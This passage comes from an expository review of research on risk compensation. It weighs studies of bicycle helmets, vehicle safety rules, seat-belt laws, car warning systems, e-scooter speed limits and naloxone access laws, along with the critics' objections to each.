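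A trial in Bordeaux seemed to find what the Norwegian experiments had not. Constant, Messiah and colleagues (*Investigating Helmet Promotion for Cyclists*, 2012) recruited 1,557 people who were borrowing a bicycle from the city and hadn't been wearing a helmet. Depending on the day they came in, they received a free helmet, a brochure about helmets, both, or neither. Each bicycle had a colour code on its rear mudguard, and cameras around the city recorded its speed and whether the rider wore a helmet.

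The cameras recorded 587 of the participants making 2,621 trips. They showed only 39 people wearing a helmet, on 99 trips. The brochure made no difference, and the effect of the free helmets faded within six months.

Messiah and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Compensation*, compared cyclists' speeds with and without helmets. Women rode at about 16 km/h either way. Men averaged 19.2 km/h with a helmet and 16.8 km/h without, and the researchers concluded that men were compensating.

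Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, argue that this doesn't follow. The trial assigned the free helmets at random, but the cyclists chose whether to wear them, and nobody had measured how fast they rode beforehand. Men who already rode fast may have been the ones who thought a helmet was a good idea. Or the same man may have ridden to work without a helmet, slowly so as not to arrive sweaty, and worn one for a long ride at the weekend. In both cases, the kind of riding would explain the helmet use. Such selection runs in the opposite direction to that in the Dutch study and makes wearers look bolder than they otherwise would.

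Randomisation could have avoided this problem if the researchers had compared everyone who was offered a helmet with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they wore one. But the free helmets raised helmet use only from about 1% of trips to 8%. Even if wearing a helmet made a rider 2.4 km/h faster, the group's average speed would have risen by less than 0.2 km/h, which would be very hard to detect.

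Radun and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 publications citing the speed result treated it as evidence of risk compensation. Two of the critics admit to making the same mistake in an earlier report. In *Risk compensation?* (2018), Schleinitz, Petzoldt and Gehlert studied people's ordinary rides in Germany and found no effect of helmets on speed.

### A helmet that protects against nothing

The boldest claim about helmets comes from an experiment that involved no bicycles. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told 80 people that they would be wearing an eye tracker, which came with two standard mounts, a bicycle helmet and a baseball cap. They randomly assigned 39 people to the helmet and 41 to the cap. The eye tracker recorded nothing, but the experimenter pretended to calibrate it.

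The participants then played an on-screen game in which each button press inflated a balloon a little and earned some imaginary money. The balloon could burst at any point, and the player would lose the money it had earned unless they had already stopped and banked it. Over 30 balloons, people in the helmet averaged 40.4 presses on balloons that didn't burst, against 31.1 for people in the cap. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. The helmet group also scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about liking thrills and new experiences. Anxiety didn't differ between the groups.

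Gamble and Walker's result isn't risk compensation in the ordinary sense, because a helmet can't protect anyone from losing imaginary money. They speculate that the helmet brings ideas of safety to mind and makes people bolder in general, without their noticing. If that were true outside the laboratory, protective equipment could encourage risks that it does nothing to reduce. They say the result would need to be replicated in real settings.

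Chance could also explain these results. Gamble and Walker measured anxiety before, during and after the task, but they measured risk taking and thrill seeking only once, after fitting the headgear. If a few more thrill seekers ended up in the helmet group by chance, they would raise both scores, and the two results would not be independent evidence of a helmet effect. A questionnaire score from before the fitting would have helped to rule this out.

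### When drivers adjust to a cyclist's helmet

A cyclist's helmet might also change how other people behave. In 2007 Walker reported an experiment in which he rode around Salisbury and Bristol with a hidden sensor on his bicycle, sometimes wearing a helmet and sometimes not. He recorded 2,355 vehicles overtaking him, and they came closer on average when he wore the helmet. He suggested that drivers saw a cyclist in a helmet as less at risk and left less room. Pedestrians in the Paris mask experiment similarly came closer to a masked stranger.

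Walker put his data online, and Olivier and Walter reanalysed them in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* (2013). After adjusting for vehicle size, city and Walker's distance from the kerb, they still found that drivers passed 5.8 centimetres closer when he wore a helmet. But the average driver had left well over a metre, so they also tested whether the helmet led more drivers to pass within one metre, the minimum that road authorities often recommend. Drivers did so in 5.2% of cases with the helmet and 4.1% without. After adjustment, the odds of passing within one metre were 13% higher with the helmet, but the difference was not statistically significant.

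They also argued that Walker had collected too much data, and that this made a false positive more likely. That is wrong, because a test at the usual 5% threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, however large the sample. But a large sample can make a tiny effect statistically significant, which is a good reason to ask whether 5.8 centimetres matters.

Walker and Robinson (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, replied that sorting every pass into "close" or "not close" discards most of the information. They added that the re-analysis had too little data for this approach and that a slightly different definition of "close" would reverse its conclusion. In their own analysis, drivers again passed closer when the rider wore a helmet, by 0.23 standard deviations.

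Olivier and Walter's re-analysis had too little data to rule out a substantial increase in close passes when the rider wore a helmet. Only about 110 vehicles passed within a metre, and the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of a close pass to 68% higher. Olivier and Walter themselves calculated that the one-metre test would need about 14,000 vehicles to detect a small effect reliably. When the threshold was moved to 1.5 metres, the odds of a close pass were 21% higher with the helmet, a statistically significant difference.

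Olivier and Walter's argument about danger is stronger. Drivers passed this cyclist slightly closer when he wore a helmet, but the difference was clearest among those who left more than two metres, where a few centimetres hardly matter. Nobody has shown that the closer passing put him in more danger. He was also the only rider in the study, and he knew when he was wearing the helmet, which might have affected how he rode.

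The dispute matters because drivers' behaviour could reduce a helmet's benefit even if the cyclist rides exactly as before. Studies of cyclists' own behaviour can't detect this kind of offsetting.

### Eighteen studies against and two in favour

Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, searched five databases for studies bearing on whether helmets make cyclists take more risks. Of the 23 studies they found, 18 did not support the idea, 3 had mixed results and 2 supported it. The two supporting studies were Walker's overtaking study and the balloon experiment, both from the same laboratory.

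The count is not decisive, because most of these studies could not have detected risk compensation. Sixteen used surveys or crash records, which compare people who wear helmets with people who don't. In German crash records, for example, cyclists without helmets were more than twice as likely to be drunk as those with helmets. American teenagers who didn't wear helmets scored higher on a scale that included smoking, bullying and skipping school. These are selection effects, differences in who chooses to wear a helmet, and they provide almost no evidence about how putting one on changes a particular person's behaviour.

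Only three of the 23 studies reviewed by Esmaeilikia and colleagues measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet, and all three came from the same group of Norwegian researchers. The review counts all three as not supporting risk compensation, including the 2011 experiment, even though the researchers who ran it thought that habitual wearers were compensating. Esmaeilikia and colleagues define risk compensation as taking more risk after putting a helmet on, and they argue that slowing down after taking one off is no evidence for it. Slowing down without a helmet doesn't prove that cyclists take more risk with one, but it is some evidence, because a theory that people adjust to how protected they feel predicts both.

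One survey avoids some of the selection problem, though the reviewers left it out because it had not been peer reviewed. Observers in New South Wales watched cyclists before and after the state made helmets compulsory. Helmet use among people aged 16 and over rose from 25% to 77%, so many of the new wearers would not have chosen to wear one. Cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often after the change, whereas we might expect more violations if helmets had made the new wearers reckless. However, some of the less careful riders may have given up cycling, which would also have raised the rate of compliance.

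Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) mentions a survey in which cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they didn't wear one. It also cites research finding that motorcyclists with helmets tended to speed, after the researchers controlled for the riders' awareness of risk. Both studies compare different people, so they have the same weakness as the surveys that point the other way.

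*Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty, 2023) reviews analyses that pool many studies of crashes. In the largest, which covers 55 studies, helmets cut the odds of a serious head injury by 60%. That figure applies to cyclists who have already crashed, so it leaves out any effect of helmets on how often people crash. If we treat odds as roughly equal to risk, cyclists with helmets would have to crash about two and a half times as often as cyclists without them to cancel this benefit. The changes in speed and passing distance reported by the studies in this section don't suggest an increase anywhere near that large. But helmets do nothing to prevent broken collarbones, so even a small rise in crashes would mean more of them.

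## Traffic laws and vehicle standards as natural experiments

Experiments like Janssen's can show how fast a belted driver goes, but they are far too small to measure effects on deaths. A traffic law changes the protection of millions of people at once. Researchers can treat it as a natural experiment, comparing people the law affected with people it didn't, without assigning anyone at random. The best-known early study of this kind examined American rules on car design and found that they had saved no lives overall.

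### Peltzman's projection

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit several safety features. Henderson's Econlib article lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that yearly road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices.

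Peltzman checked this against the actual death rate. The rules applied to every new car in the country, so he had no unregulated group for comparison and had to estimate what would have happened without the rules. He fitted an equation to national figures for 1947 to 1965, linking the death rate to income, alcohol consumption, speed, the share of young drivers and a few other factors. He then used the later values of those factors to predict the death rate for 1966 to 1972. If the rules worked, the actual rate should have been lower than predicted.

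In the interview with Peltzman and Strong, Peltzman recalls that his research assistant did the calculation and couldn't find any overall benefit from vehicle safety standards. Fewer people than predicted had died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists had died. There were also more accidents, though they tended to be less harmful. Peltzman attributed this to drivers taking more risks in safer cars.

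If the engineers were right about the devices, the offset share was about 100%. But some of the shortfall in lives saved had nothing to do with driving, because many buyers would have paid for belts or padding without any law. Peltzman counted this as one reason the rules achieved less than the engineers expected. If half of cars would have had the devices anyway, the rules could have prevented only about half of the deaths the engineers credited to them. In his longer monograph, Peltzman described the evidence more cautiously, as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

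### Robertson's objections

Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's conclusion. He objected, among other things, that Peltzman had grouped motorcyclist deaths with pedestrian deaths because both groups were outside cars. The number of motorcycles was growing quickly in those years, which would increase motorcyclist deaths even if car drivers behaved exactly as before.

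Robertson found that regulation had no effect on pedestrian deaths and that helmet laws had reduced deaths among motorcyclists. He also objected to some of Peltzman's proxy variables. Once Robertson removed these and accounted for motorcycles, Peltzman's model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths.

Peltzman no longer strongly defends the statistics in his seat-belt work. He told an interviewer that if an undergraduate handed in that work today, he would ask her to redo it. He still defends the question, which he calls well posed, and the theory behind it.

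The pedestrian result matters most because a padded dashboard has no direct effect on pedestrians, so a rise in their deaths would be hard to explain without worse driving. Robertson's analysis removed that rise. However, both his analysis and Peltzman's depend on yearly figures for one country, and 1947 to 1965 is only 19 years, so a different choice of variables can easily change the answer. Peltzman was right that an engineering forecast may overstate what a rule will achieve, and that researchers have to count deaths outside the car, but his evidence doesn't establish a complete offset.

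The idea lasted anyway. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, noted that many researchers thought the standards had failed to save lives and inferred from this that safer cars lead to more dangerous driving. The researchers could only infer this because death counts don't measure how people drive.

### What a total can hide

The opposite inference is just as risky. Suppose that car crashes kill 35,000 occupants and 5,000 people outside the cars each year, roughly as in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s. Suppose also that a new device halves an occupant's chance of dying in a crash, and that drivers' response to it leads to 10% more crashes of every kind.

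| Yearly deaths | Before | Device added, same driving | Device added, 10% more crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside cars | 35,000 | 17,500 | 19,250 |
| Outside cars | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Total | 40,000 | 22,500 | 24,750 |

The total falls by 15,250, which gives no hint that people are driving worse. The device should have saved 17,500 lives, so the offset share is 2,250/17,500, or 13%. Crashes would have to rise by 78% before the total got back to 40,000. A falling total is therefore good evidence that a device saves lives, but it provides very little evidence about whether drivers have changed.

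Deaths outside the car are more informative because a seat belt has no direct effect on them. They also matter in their own right. In this example, 500 more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists die each year because of a device that does nothing to protect them.

Car racing provides a real example of large compensation alongside a large benefit. Henderson cites a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison of a NASCAR rule that required drivers in the American stock-car series to wear a head-and-neck restraint. The restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while the number of accidents per race rose. This result may not apply to ordinary driving, because racing drivers earn their living by taking risks and there are no pedestrians on the track.

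This test works less well for devices that prevent crashes, because they protect people outside the car too. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites research which found that anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control benefited other people enough to justify making the systems compulsory. Pedestrian deaths could therefore fall even if such a device had made drivers somewhat more reckless.

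### Britain's belt law

Britain made wearing seat belts compulsory in the front seats of cars in 1983. John Adams, who thought Wilde's theory untestable, was a prominent opponent of the law. He had compared road deaths in different countries and found that countries with belt laws had done no better than those without. He argued that belted drivers would pass the danger on to pedestrians and cyclists.

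Front-seat deaths fell after the law took effect. Adams attributed much of the fall to a crackdown on drink-driving in the same year. Harvey and Durbin (1986) analysed the monthly casualty figures and concluded that the law had protected people in the front seats. But they also found a significant rise in deaths among people outside cars, as Adams had predicted.

Comparing countries with and without belt laws doesn't settle the matter, because they differ in many other ways. Britain's figures cover only one law in one country, so anything else that changed in 1983 could have affected the result.

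### Belt laws state by state

American states passed their belt laws at different times, which allows a better comparison. New York's law took effect in December 1984, and by the late 1990s every state except New Hampshire had a general belt law. A recession or safer new cars affect states with and without a law, so researchers can separate these national changes from the law's effect.

Evans and Graham (1991) used these differences between states in data from 1984 to 1987 and found a significant rise in deaths among people outside cars. (This is the economist William Evans, not the road-safety researcher Leonard Evans.) They had no figures on belt use, so they could only relate deaths to whether a state had a law. That treats all laws alike, although belt use rose from 16% to 52% when New York passed its law and stayed at 50% when Maine passed one.

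Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, added figures on belt use, mostly from counts by observers at junctions. Their data cover all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, with some gaps in the early years.

People are more likely to wear seat belts where the roads are dangerous, and more people die on dangerous roads, so a simple comparison of states can make belts appear to increase deaths. Cohen and Einav dealt with this problem in stages. The table gives the percentage change in deaths per mile driven for each 1% rise in belt use.

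| What they compared | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Different states | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| Each state with itself over time | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Only the changes in belt use that laws caused | −0.13 | −0.04 (not significant) |

The top row reproduces the kind of result that led some earlier researchers to accept Peltzman's theory. Comparing each state with itself over time removes lasting differences between states, such as mountains or bad weather, and the signs reverse. But the danger within a state can also change. If deaths rise one year, frightened drivers may buckle up more and the state may pay for a belt campaign, which would again make belts look less useful than they are.

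The last row uses a method called instrumental variables. In simplified form, Cohen and Einav estimated two equations:

$$U_{st} = a_s + b_t + c\,L_{st} + \dots$$

$$D_{st} = \alpha_s + \tau_t + \theta\,\hat U_{st} + \dots$$

Here $U_{st}$ is the logarithm of belt use in state $s$ and year $t$, $D_{st}$ is the logarithm of the death rate, and $L_{st}$ is the type of belt law the state had. The terms $a_s$ and $\alpha_s$ capture lasting differences between states, $b_t$ and $\tau_t$ capture changes that affect the whole country, and the dots stand for controls such as income and speed limits. The first equation predicts belt use, $\hat U_{st}$, from the law and the controls. The second relates deaths to this prediction instead of to actual belt use, so a sudden scare that makes people buckle up no longer affects the estimate of $\theta$.

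Seat belt laws had a large effect on belt use. Secondary laws, which let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, raised belt use by about 11 percentage points. Primary laws, which let police stop a car for a belt violation alone, raised it by about 22 points. When four states temporarily repealed their laws, belt use dropped sharply, then rose again once the laws returned.

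The method only works if states didn't pass laws in response to rising deaths, and if the laws affected deaths only through belt use. Cohen and Einav found no significant trend in deaths before the laws. They also cite a government history that attributes the laws' timing mostly to politics and crowded legislative agendas. The second condition is harder to test, because a state might launch a general safety campaign alongside its belt law.

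Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Raising belt use from 68% to the government's target of 90% would therefore save about 3,000 lives a year. The logarithmic version of the model gives about 1,500, while the federal road safety agency had expected 5,536.

It would be a mistake to treat the whole gap as offsetting, which would give an offset share of between 46% and 73%. Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to how the agency measured belt use, which it estimated from drivers in fatal crashes rather than drivers passing a junction. Careful people may also be the first to obey a belt law, and belts save fewer lives among people who rarely crash. Cohen and Einav looked for signs that belts save more lives once less careful drivers start wearing them, but found none.

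### How many deaths outside the car?

Their estimates for people outside cars better isolate the effect of driving, and we can use them to calculate a rough offset share. In the version without logarithms, higher belt use adds 0.0007 to the death rate outside cars for every 0.0052 it removes inside them, so the added deaths would cancel about 13% of the lives saved in cars. In the version with logarithms, deaths outside cars fall slightly, which adds about 5% to the lives saved.

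Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, and both are imprecise. At the upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals, third-party deaths would cancel about 40% of the lives saved in one version and 21% in the other. A complete offset through deaths outside cars is therefore very unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. These shares don't capture any extra risk that drivers took with their own lives, because the figures for deaths inside cars already include it.

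One result still looks like compensation. When Cohen and Einav related deaths directly to the laws, the version with logarithms showed about 9% more deaths outside cars under primary laws and about 6% fewer inside them. Because far more people die inside cars, the extra deaths would cancel only about a fifth of the lives saved. Cohen and Einav don't explain the increase, which disappears in the version without logarithms.

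The security writer Bruce Schneier presented the study as evidence against the "risk thermostat" described in a paper by Adams. Several readers of Schneier's *Seat Belt Usage and Compensating Behavior* (2008) objected that deaths are a poor measure of driving, since a reckless driver with a belt may well survive. The figures for people outside cars partly address this objection. Cohen and Einav also checked police accident counts in 17 states over six years and found no significant effect of belt use, although many minor crashes are never reported to the police.

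Nobody had figures on how much people walked or cycled in each state, and this gap is harder to fill. If people walk less because traffic is faster, pedestrian deaths may stay level even though walking has become more dangerous.

### Later studies of the same laws

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced Cohen and Einav's estimates of the laws' effects and extended the data to 2019, adding years in which 21 states upgraded from a secondary to a primary law. They also used a newer statistical method, because the older one can give biased results when a law's effect grows over time or differs between states.

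Primary laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. The results for secondary laws were weaker and depended on the method. Anderson and colleagues also tracked the death rate before and after each primary law. It showed no unusual trend beforehand, then was about 5% lower in the year the law took effect and about 8 or 9% lower after four years or more. Wilde's theory predicts that the benefit will fade, but it concerns risk per hour or per head, whereas these figures are deaths per mile.

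The main estimates show no effect on people outside cars. But Cohen and Einav had given every state equal weight, so Wyoming counted as much as California. When Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, upgrading to a primary law was associated with significantly more deaths among people outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis. The weighted results are arguably more relevant to total harm, since most pedestrians live in populous states. However, the rise that Cohen and Einav couldn't explain was no longer statistically significant once the data extended to 2019. With so many versions, a few would probably show an effect by chance.

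Jung (2025), in *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects*, used primary belt laws to try out a new statistical method. The method estimates how much a law changes belt use and how much belt use changes the risk of death, then combines the two. It produces a separate estimate for each unit in the data, and in more than 95% of these estimates the law reduced the risk.

This result provides little evidence for or against offsetting, because Jung counted only deaths inside cars. His data also come from the federal record of fatal crashes, and age, time of day and whether the person was driving were among the factors that best explained the differences between units. To the extent that the analysis compares people who were already in a fatal crash, it can't detect an increase in the number of crashes.

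### Speeding tickets in Israel

A more direct approach is to measure driving itself. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* used every speeding ticket that Israeli police issued to private cars in 2018, about 133,000. The researchers matched the tickets to 6,318 car models and compared models with and without three warning systems. The first warns drivers when they drift out of their lane, the second when they get too close to the car ahead, and the third when a pedestrian or cyclist is near.

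After allowing for the number of cars, the distance driven and the type of car, the researchers found that car models with a warning system had 11% to 14% more speeding tickets. When they also allowed for parking tickets, as a sign of how willing a model's drivers were to break rules, the overall difference disappeared, but a difference remained among models with many parking tickets. For a model with 50 parking tickets, the estimates imply about 22% more speeding tickets with the lane warning than without it.

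The researchers conclude that the systems affect drivers who are already prone to violations. But they counted parking tickets per model, not per car, so a popular model can have more tickets because there are more of those cars on the road. They adjusted for the number of cars, though perhaps not fully. People who buy cars with the latest safety systems may also differ from other drivers, and the study didn't follow anyone from an old car to a new one.

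Peterson, Hoffer and Millner (1995) found that drivers with airbags drove more aggressively and endangered others. Hoffer returned to the question with Harless in 2003. They attributed the pattern to the kind of people who got cars with airbags, and found no evidence that airbags had changed how anyone drove.

We also can't calculate an offset share from the Israeli figures without knowing how many crashes the warnings prevented and how many the extra speeding caused.

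### Scooters that lost their fast mode

Choi, Yoo and Lee (2026), in *Do E-Scooter Speed Governance Policies Reduce Harsh Acceleration and Deceleration?*, could follow the same people before and after a rental company removed a riding mode. The South Korean company Swing rented out electric scooters with three modes: Standard, limited to about 25 km/h; Economy, limited to about 20 km/h; and Turbo, which had no such limit. Swing removed Turbo everywhere in December 2023, and Turbo's share of trips fell from 55% to 1%.

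Unlike a seat belt, a speed limit takes an option away from the rider. Riders can no longer save time with a higher top speed, but they can still accelerate harder and brake later.

Choi and colleagues had records of 19.5 million trips in 52 cities from before the ban, and tested the ban's effect on a sample of about 2 million trips that included December. Since every city lost Turbo at once, they compared cities where riders had used it a lot with cities where riders had hardly used it. In a city with average Turbo use, the ban reduced the share of trips with a harsh acceleration by 6.2 percentage points and the share with harsh braking by 5.3 points.

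Part of this drop follows almost automatically from how harsh changes in speed were measured. The scooters recorded their speed about every ten seconds, and the researchers called a change harsh if it averaged more than 0.5 metres per second squared between two readings, which is about 18 km/h over ten seconds. A scooter limited to 25 km/h can gain that much only if it starts below about 7 km/h. This measure may also miss a rider who brakes hard for one second and then speeds up again.

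The researchers looked for compensation by examining only trips in the slower modes. They compared 24,357 riders who had used Turbo shortly before the ban with 79,700 who had never used it. After the ban, the former Turbo riders' harsh accelerations rose by 0.04 standard deviations relative to the other group, and their harsh braking by 0.06.

Choi and colleagues call the two groups statistically indistinguishable and conclude that riders did not compensate. The differences are small, but with groups this large, even a difference of 0.04 standard deviations is more than five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

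Before the ban, an average Turbo trip had 0.25 more harsh accelerations and 0.34 more cases of harsh braking than a Standard trip. If riders' changes vary about as much as single trips do, the former Turbo riders added about 0.02 harsh accelerations and 0.04 cases of harsh braking per trip after the ban, so the offset share is roughly 10%.

Even that may not be compensation. Before the ban, these riders could save the slower modes for crowded streets and use Turbo on open roads. Afterwards they had to use the slower modes everywhere, so their average trip in those modes could become harsher even if they rode the same way on any given street.

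The study covers only one month after the ban and can't show where any riders who left Swing went. Some may have switched to a competitor, since Swing had about a third of South Korea's shared scooters and similar vehicles. Choi and colleagues also had no injury records, so they couldn't tell whether riders or pedestrians were safer.

Two Finnish studies counted injuries. Tampere limited scooters to 15 km/h at night, and researchers found no associated fall in injuries. Helsinki combined day and night speed limits with a ban on weekend nights, and injuries per ride fell by about half. Neither study recorded how people rode, so we don't know whether riders' behaviour contributed to the difference.

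## Naloxone and other drug harm reduction

Economists have also used state laws to study naloxone, a drug that reverses an opioid overdose. Opioids such as heroin and fentanyl slow a person's breathing, and an overdose can stop it. Naloxone blocks the receptors that opioids act on, so the person starts breathing again. Kerensky and Walley (2017), in *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits*, describe how bystanders with some training can give it by injection or nasal spray. It can bring on sudden withdrawal in people who have taken opioids, and has no effect on anyone else.

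Naloxone raises much the same worry as seat belts. If an overdose is less likely to kill, people may take more opioids or choose stronger ones. Economists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance.

Police in Dayton, Ohio, complained that they had revived the same man 20 times. That doesn't show risk compensation, because he survived to overdose again and may have used opioids exactly as he would have without naloxone. Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, expected naloxone to increase opioid use both by making users bolder and by keeping them alive, and their estimates combine the two effects.

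### Doleac and Mukherjee's study

Americans used to need their own prescription to get naloxone. States then began to let people obtain it for somebody else, or buy it at a pharmacy under a standing order, which is a general prescription that covers anyone who asks. Doleac and Mukherjee compared places whose state had passed such a law with places whose state hadn't yet done so. Most of their data were monthly, ran from 2010 to 2015 and came from areas with a town or city of at least 40,000 people. In simplified form, they estimated

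$$Y_{jt} = \beta N_{jt} + \alpha_j + m_t + S_j t + \dots$$

Here $Y_{jt}$ is an outcome such as the death rate in place $j$ at time $t$, and $N_{jt}$ is 1 once the state has an access law and 0 before. As in Cohen and Einav's seat-belt equations, $\alpha_j$ and $m_t$ account for differences between places and between dates. The term $S_j t$ gives each state its own straight-line trend, and the dots stand for police numbers and other opioid laws. The effect of an access law is $\beta$.

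| Outcome | Change after an access law |
|---|---|
| Google searches for naloxone | +7% |
| Google searches for drug rehab | −1.4% (weak evidence) |
| Arrests for possessing opioids | +17% |
| Arrests for selling opioids | +27% |
| Opioid-related emergency room visits | +15% |
| Opioid-related theft | +30% (weak evidence) |
| All theft | +0.3% (not significant) |
| Opioid-related deaths | +1% (not significant) |

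The rise in theft is small in raw figures, at about five extra opioid-related thefts a year in a city of a million people.

Doleac and Mukherjee concluded that naloxone had made each use of opioids less deadly, but that people used them so much more that deaths didn't fall. If emergency visits are a good guide to overdoses, a 15% rise in overdoses would cancel a 13% fall in the chance that each one kills. But deaths would also stay level if the laws got naloxone to few people and nobody changed their behaviour.

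The estimate for deaths is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 10% relative to the 2010 death rate, so the laws could have saved a fair number of lives without this study detecting it.

Doleac and Mukherjee also split the country into four regions. An asterisk marks the results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Region | Opioid-related deaths | Opioid-related emergency visits |
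|---|---|---|
| Midwest | +14%* | +24% |
| South | +9% | +19%* |
| Northeast | −9% | −1% |
| West | −10% | +2% |

The Midwestern figure got the most attention because it implies that a lifesaving drug had increased deaths. It depends heavily on which states are in the sample. Without Michigan, the effect shrinks by about a third and is no longer significant. The Northeastern estimate is even less stable, since leaving out New York turns the fall in deaths into a rise larger than the Midwest's.

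Access laws also seemed to do more harm where there were few drug treatment centres, though the differences could have been due to chance. Doleac and Mukherjee wanted more treatment alongside naloxone, so that people who survived an overdose could get help. They never recommended withdrawing naloxone.

They did find some evidence against other explanations. Deaths from suicide, heart disease and car accidents didn't change after the laws, which is what we would expect if the method was measuring the effect of naloxone and not a general decline in health or rise in recklessness.

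The published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022), appeared four years later with a more neutral title. In the abstract, Doleac and Mukherjee still report more emergency visits and more theft, but they drop the claims about the Midwest and fentanyl and change "no reduction" in deaths to "no net measurable reduction". The new wording fits the wide confidence interval better.

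### Dates, fentanyl and the supply of naloxone

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The moral hazard of quantitative social science* (2018), was suspicious of any argument in which a measure's indirect effect outweighs its direct one. A rise in Midwestern deaths would mean an offset share above 100%, which happens in the earlier price model only when danger is the main deterrent. Gelman also couldn't see the Midwestern jump in the plotted data once he ignored the curves the researchers had drawn through it.

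Other critics asked whether the analysis used the right dates for the laws. In five states, a pilot programme or a related law could justify a different date, such as June 2010 instead of July 2015 for Washington. Doleac and Mukherjee reran the analysis with the other dates and got nearly the same results.

Fentanyl is a more serious problem. Dealers began mixing this drug, which is far stronger than heroin, into the heroin supply around 2013, just as most states were preparing their access laws. Suppose a state's death rate had been rising by 1 a year and then rose by 5 in the year that both fentanyl and the law arrived. A straight-line trend accounts for only 1 of those 5. Unless fentanyl reached states without a law at the same time, the estimated effect of naloxone will include much of the rest. Doleac and Mukherjee also tried curved trends and found similar results, but they acknowledge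 that this strained the data.

Doleac and Mukherjee suggest that naloxone encouraged the spread of fentanyl by making users less careful about what was in their heroin. An article in The Conversation replied that this was only an inference, because data on fentanyl are too unreliable to control for. Doleac and Mukherjee also note that users in the West mostly had black tar heroin, which doesn't mix easily with fentanyl, as a possible reason why deaths fell there. But if fentanyl spread more slowly in the West, deaths would have risen less there whatever naloxone did, which is a simpler explanation for the regional pattern.

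Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, objected that passing a law doesn't give everyone immediate access to naloxone (Baltimore City Health Department, 2018). Baltimore is one of the two places that Doleac and Mukherjee use to show that the laws increased supply. One city programme gave out about 500 kits a year until 2014 and more than 9,300 in 2016. However, Maryland's law took effect in October 2015 and the study's data end that December, so most of this increase came too late to affect the results.

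The study also covers ten months or less for about half of the access laws nationwide. By the end of 2015, 40 states and Washington, D.C., had such laws, and 21 of the 41 had taken effect that year.

In *The moral hazard of life-saving innovations* (2018), a reply to their critics, Doleac and Mukherjee said they were measuring the effect of the laws, not of naloxone itself. They argued that the estimates would be close to zero if the laws hadn't increased access, so finding effects suggests that access did improve. This holds only if nothing else raised the estimates, and fentanyl could raise emergency visits and arrests even in a state where no one had naloxone.

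*A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* (Alexeev, 2026) re-analyses that study and reports that its law dates are wrong, its statistical tests are invalid and nobody can verify where its Google data came from. Alexeev then used a triple-difference design, which adds a further comparison to the usual one between states with and without a law. After correcting the errors, he found that access laws did not increase opioid-related emergency admissions.

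Filter, a magazine sympathetic to harm reduction, reports in *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* that fifteen states lacked hospital data for some quarters and that the figures for ten states didn't match those in the original study. It adds that Alexeev couldn't reproduce the arrest results from the public crime data, which show almost no opioid-related theft in 2015.

Alexeev's result matters because the rise in emergency visits was the best evidence that people were using more opioids. Without that rise, a flat death rate suggests that the laws had done little so far, and we don't need to assume that increased use cancelled their benefit.

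### Studies that found fewer deaths

Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2017), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, studied the same kind of law and found that it reduced opioid-related deaths by 9 to 11%, with no increase in the recreational use of prescription painkillers. Doleac and Mukherjee argue that their own estimates are more precise because they used monthly, local data rather than yearly state figures, and that they controlled for more laws. But Rees and colleagues' data went back to 1999, so they could follow the earliest laws for much longer. The two results are also closer than they sound, because a fall of 8% is just inside Doleac and Mukherjee's confidence interval.

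The length of follow-up may explain part of the difference. Peet, Powell and Pacula (2024), in *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone*, examined access laws together with new naloxone products. A chart in NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* shows no clear trend in death rates before a law and a steady decline after it, reaching about one fewer death per 100,000 people after two years. A study that covers only the first few months would miss most of such a decline.

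Xuan, Walley and colleagues (2024), in *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time*, used dispensing records to measure naloxone supply, rather than using a law as a proxy for it. Walley had signed the standing orders for all but one of the major pharmacy chains in Massachusetts, and the pharmacies had to report every kit they dispensed. With records from the remaining chain, the researchers could date the first kit dispensed in each town. Between 2013 and 2018, pharmacies dispensed kits under a standing order in 214 of the state's 351 towns and cities.

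The researchers used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the period before a change and looks for a break afterwards:

$$\log(\text{death rate}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 P + \beta_3 k + \dots$$

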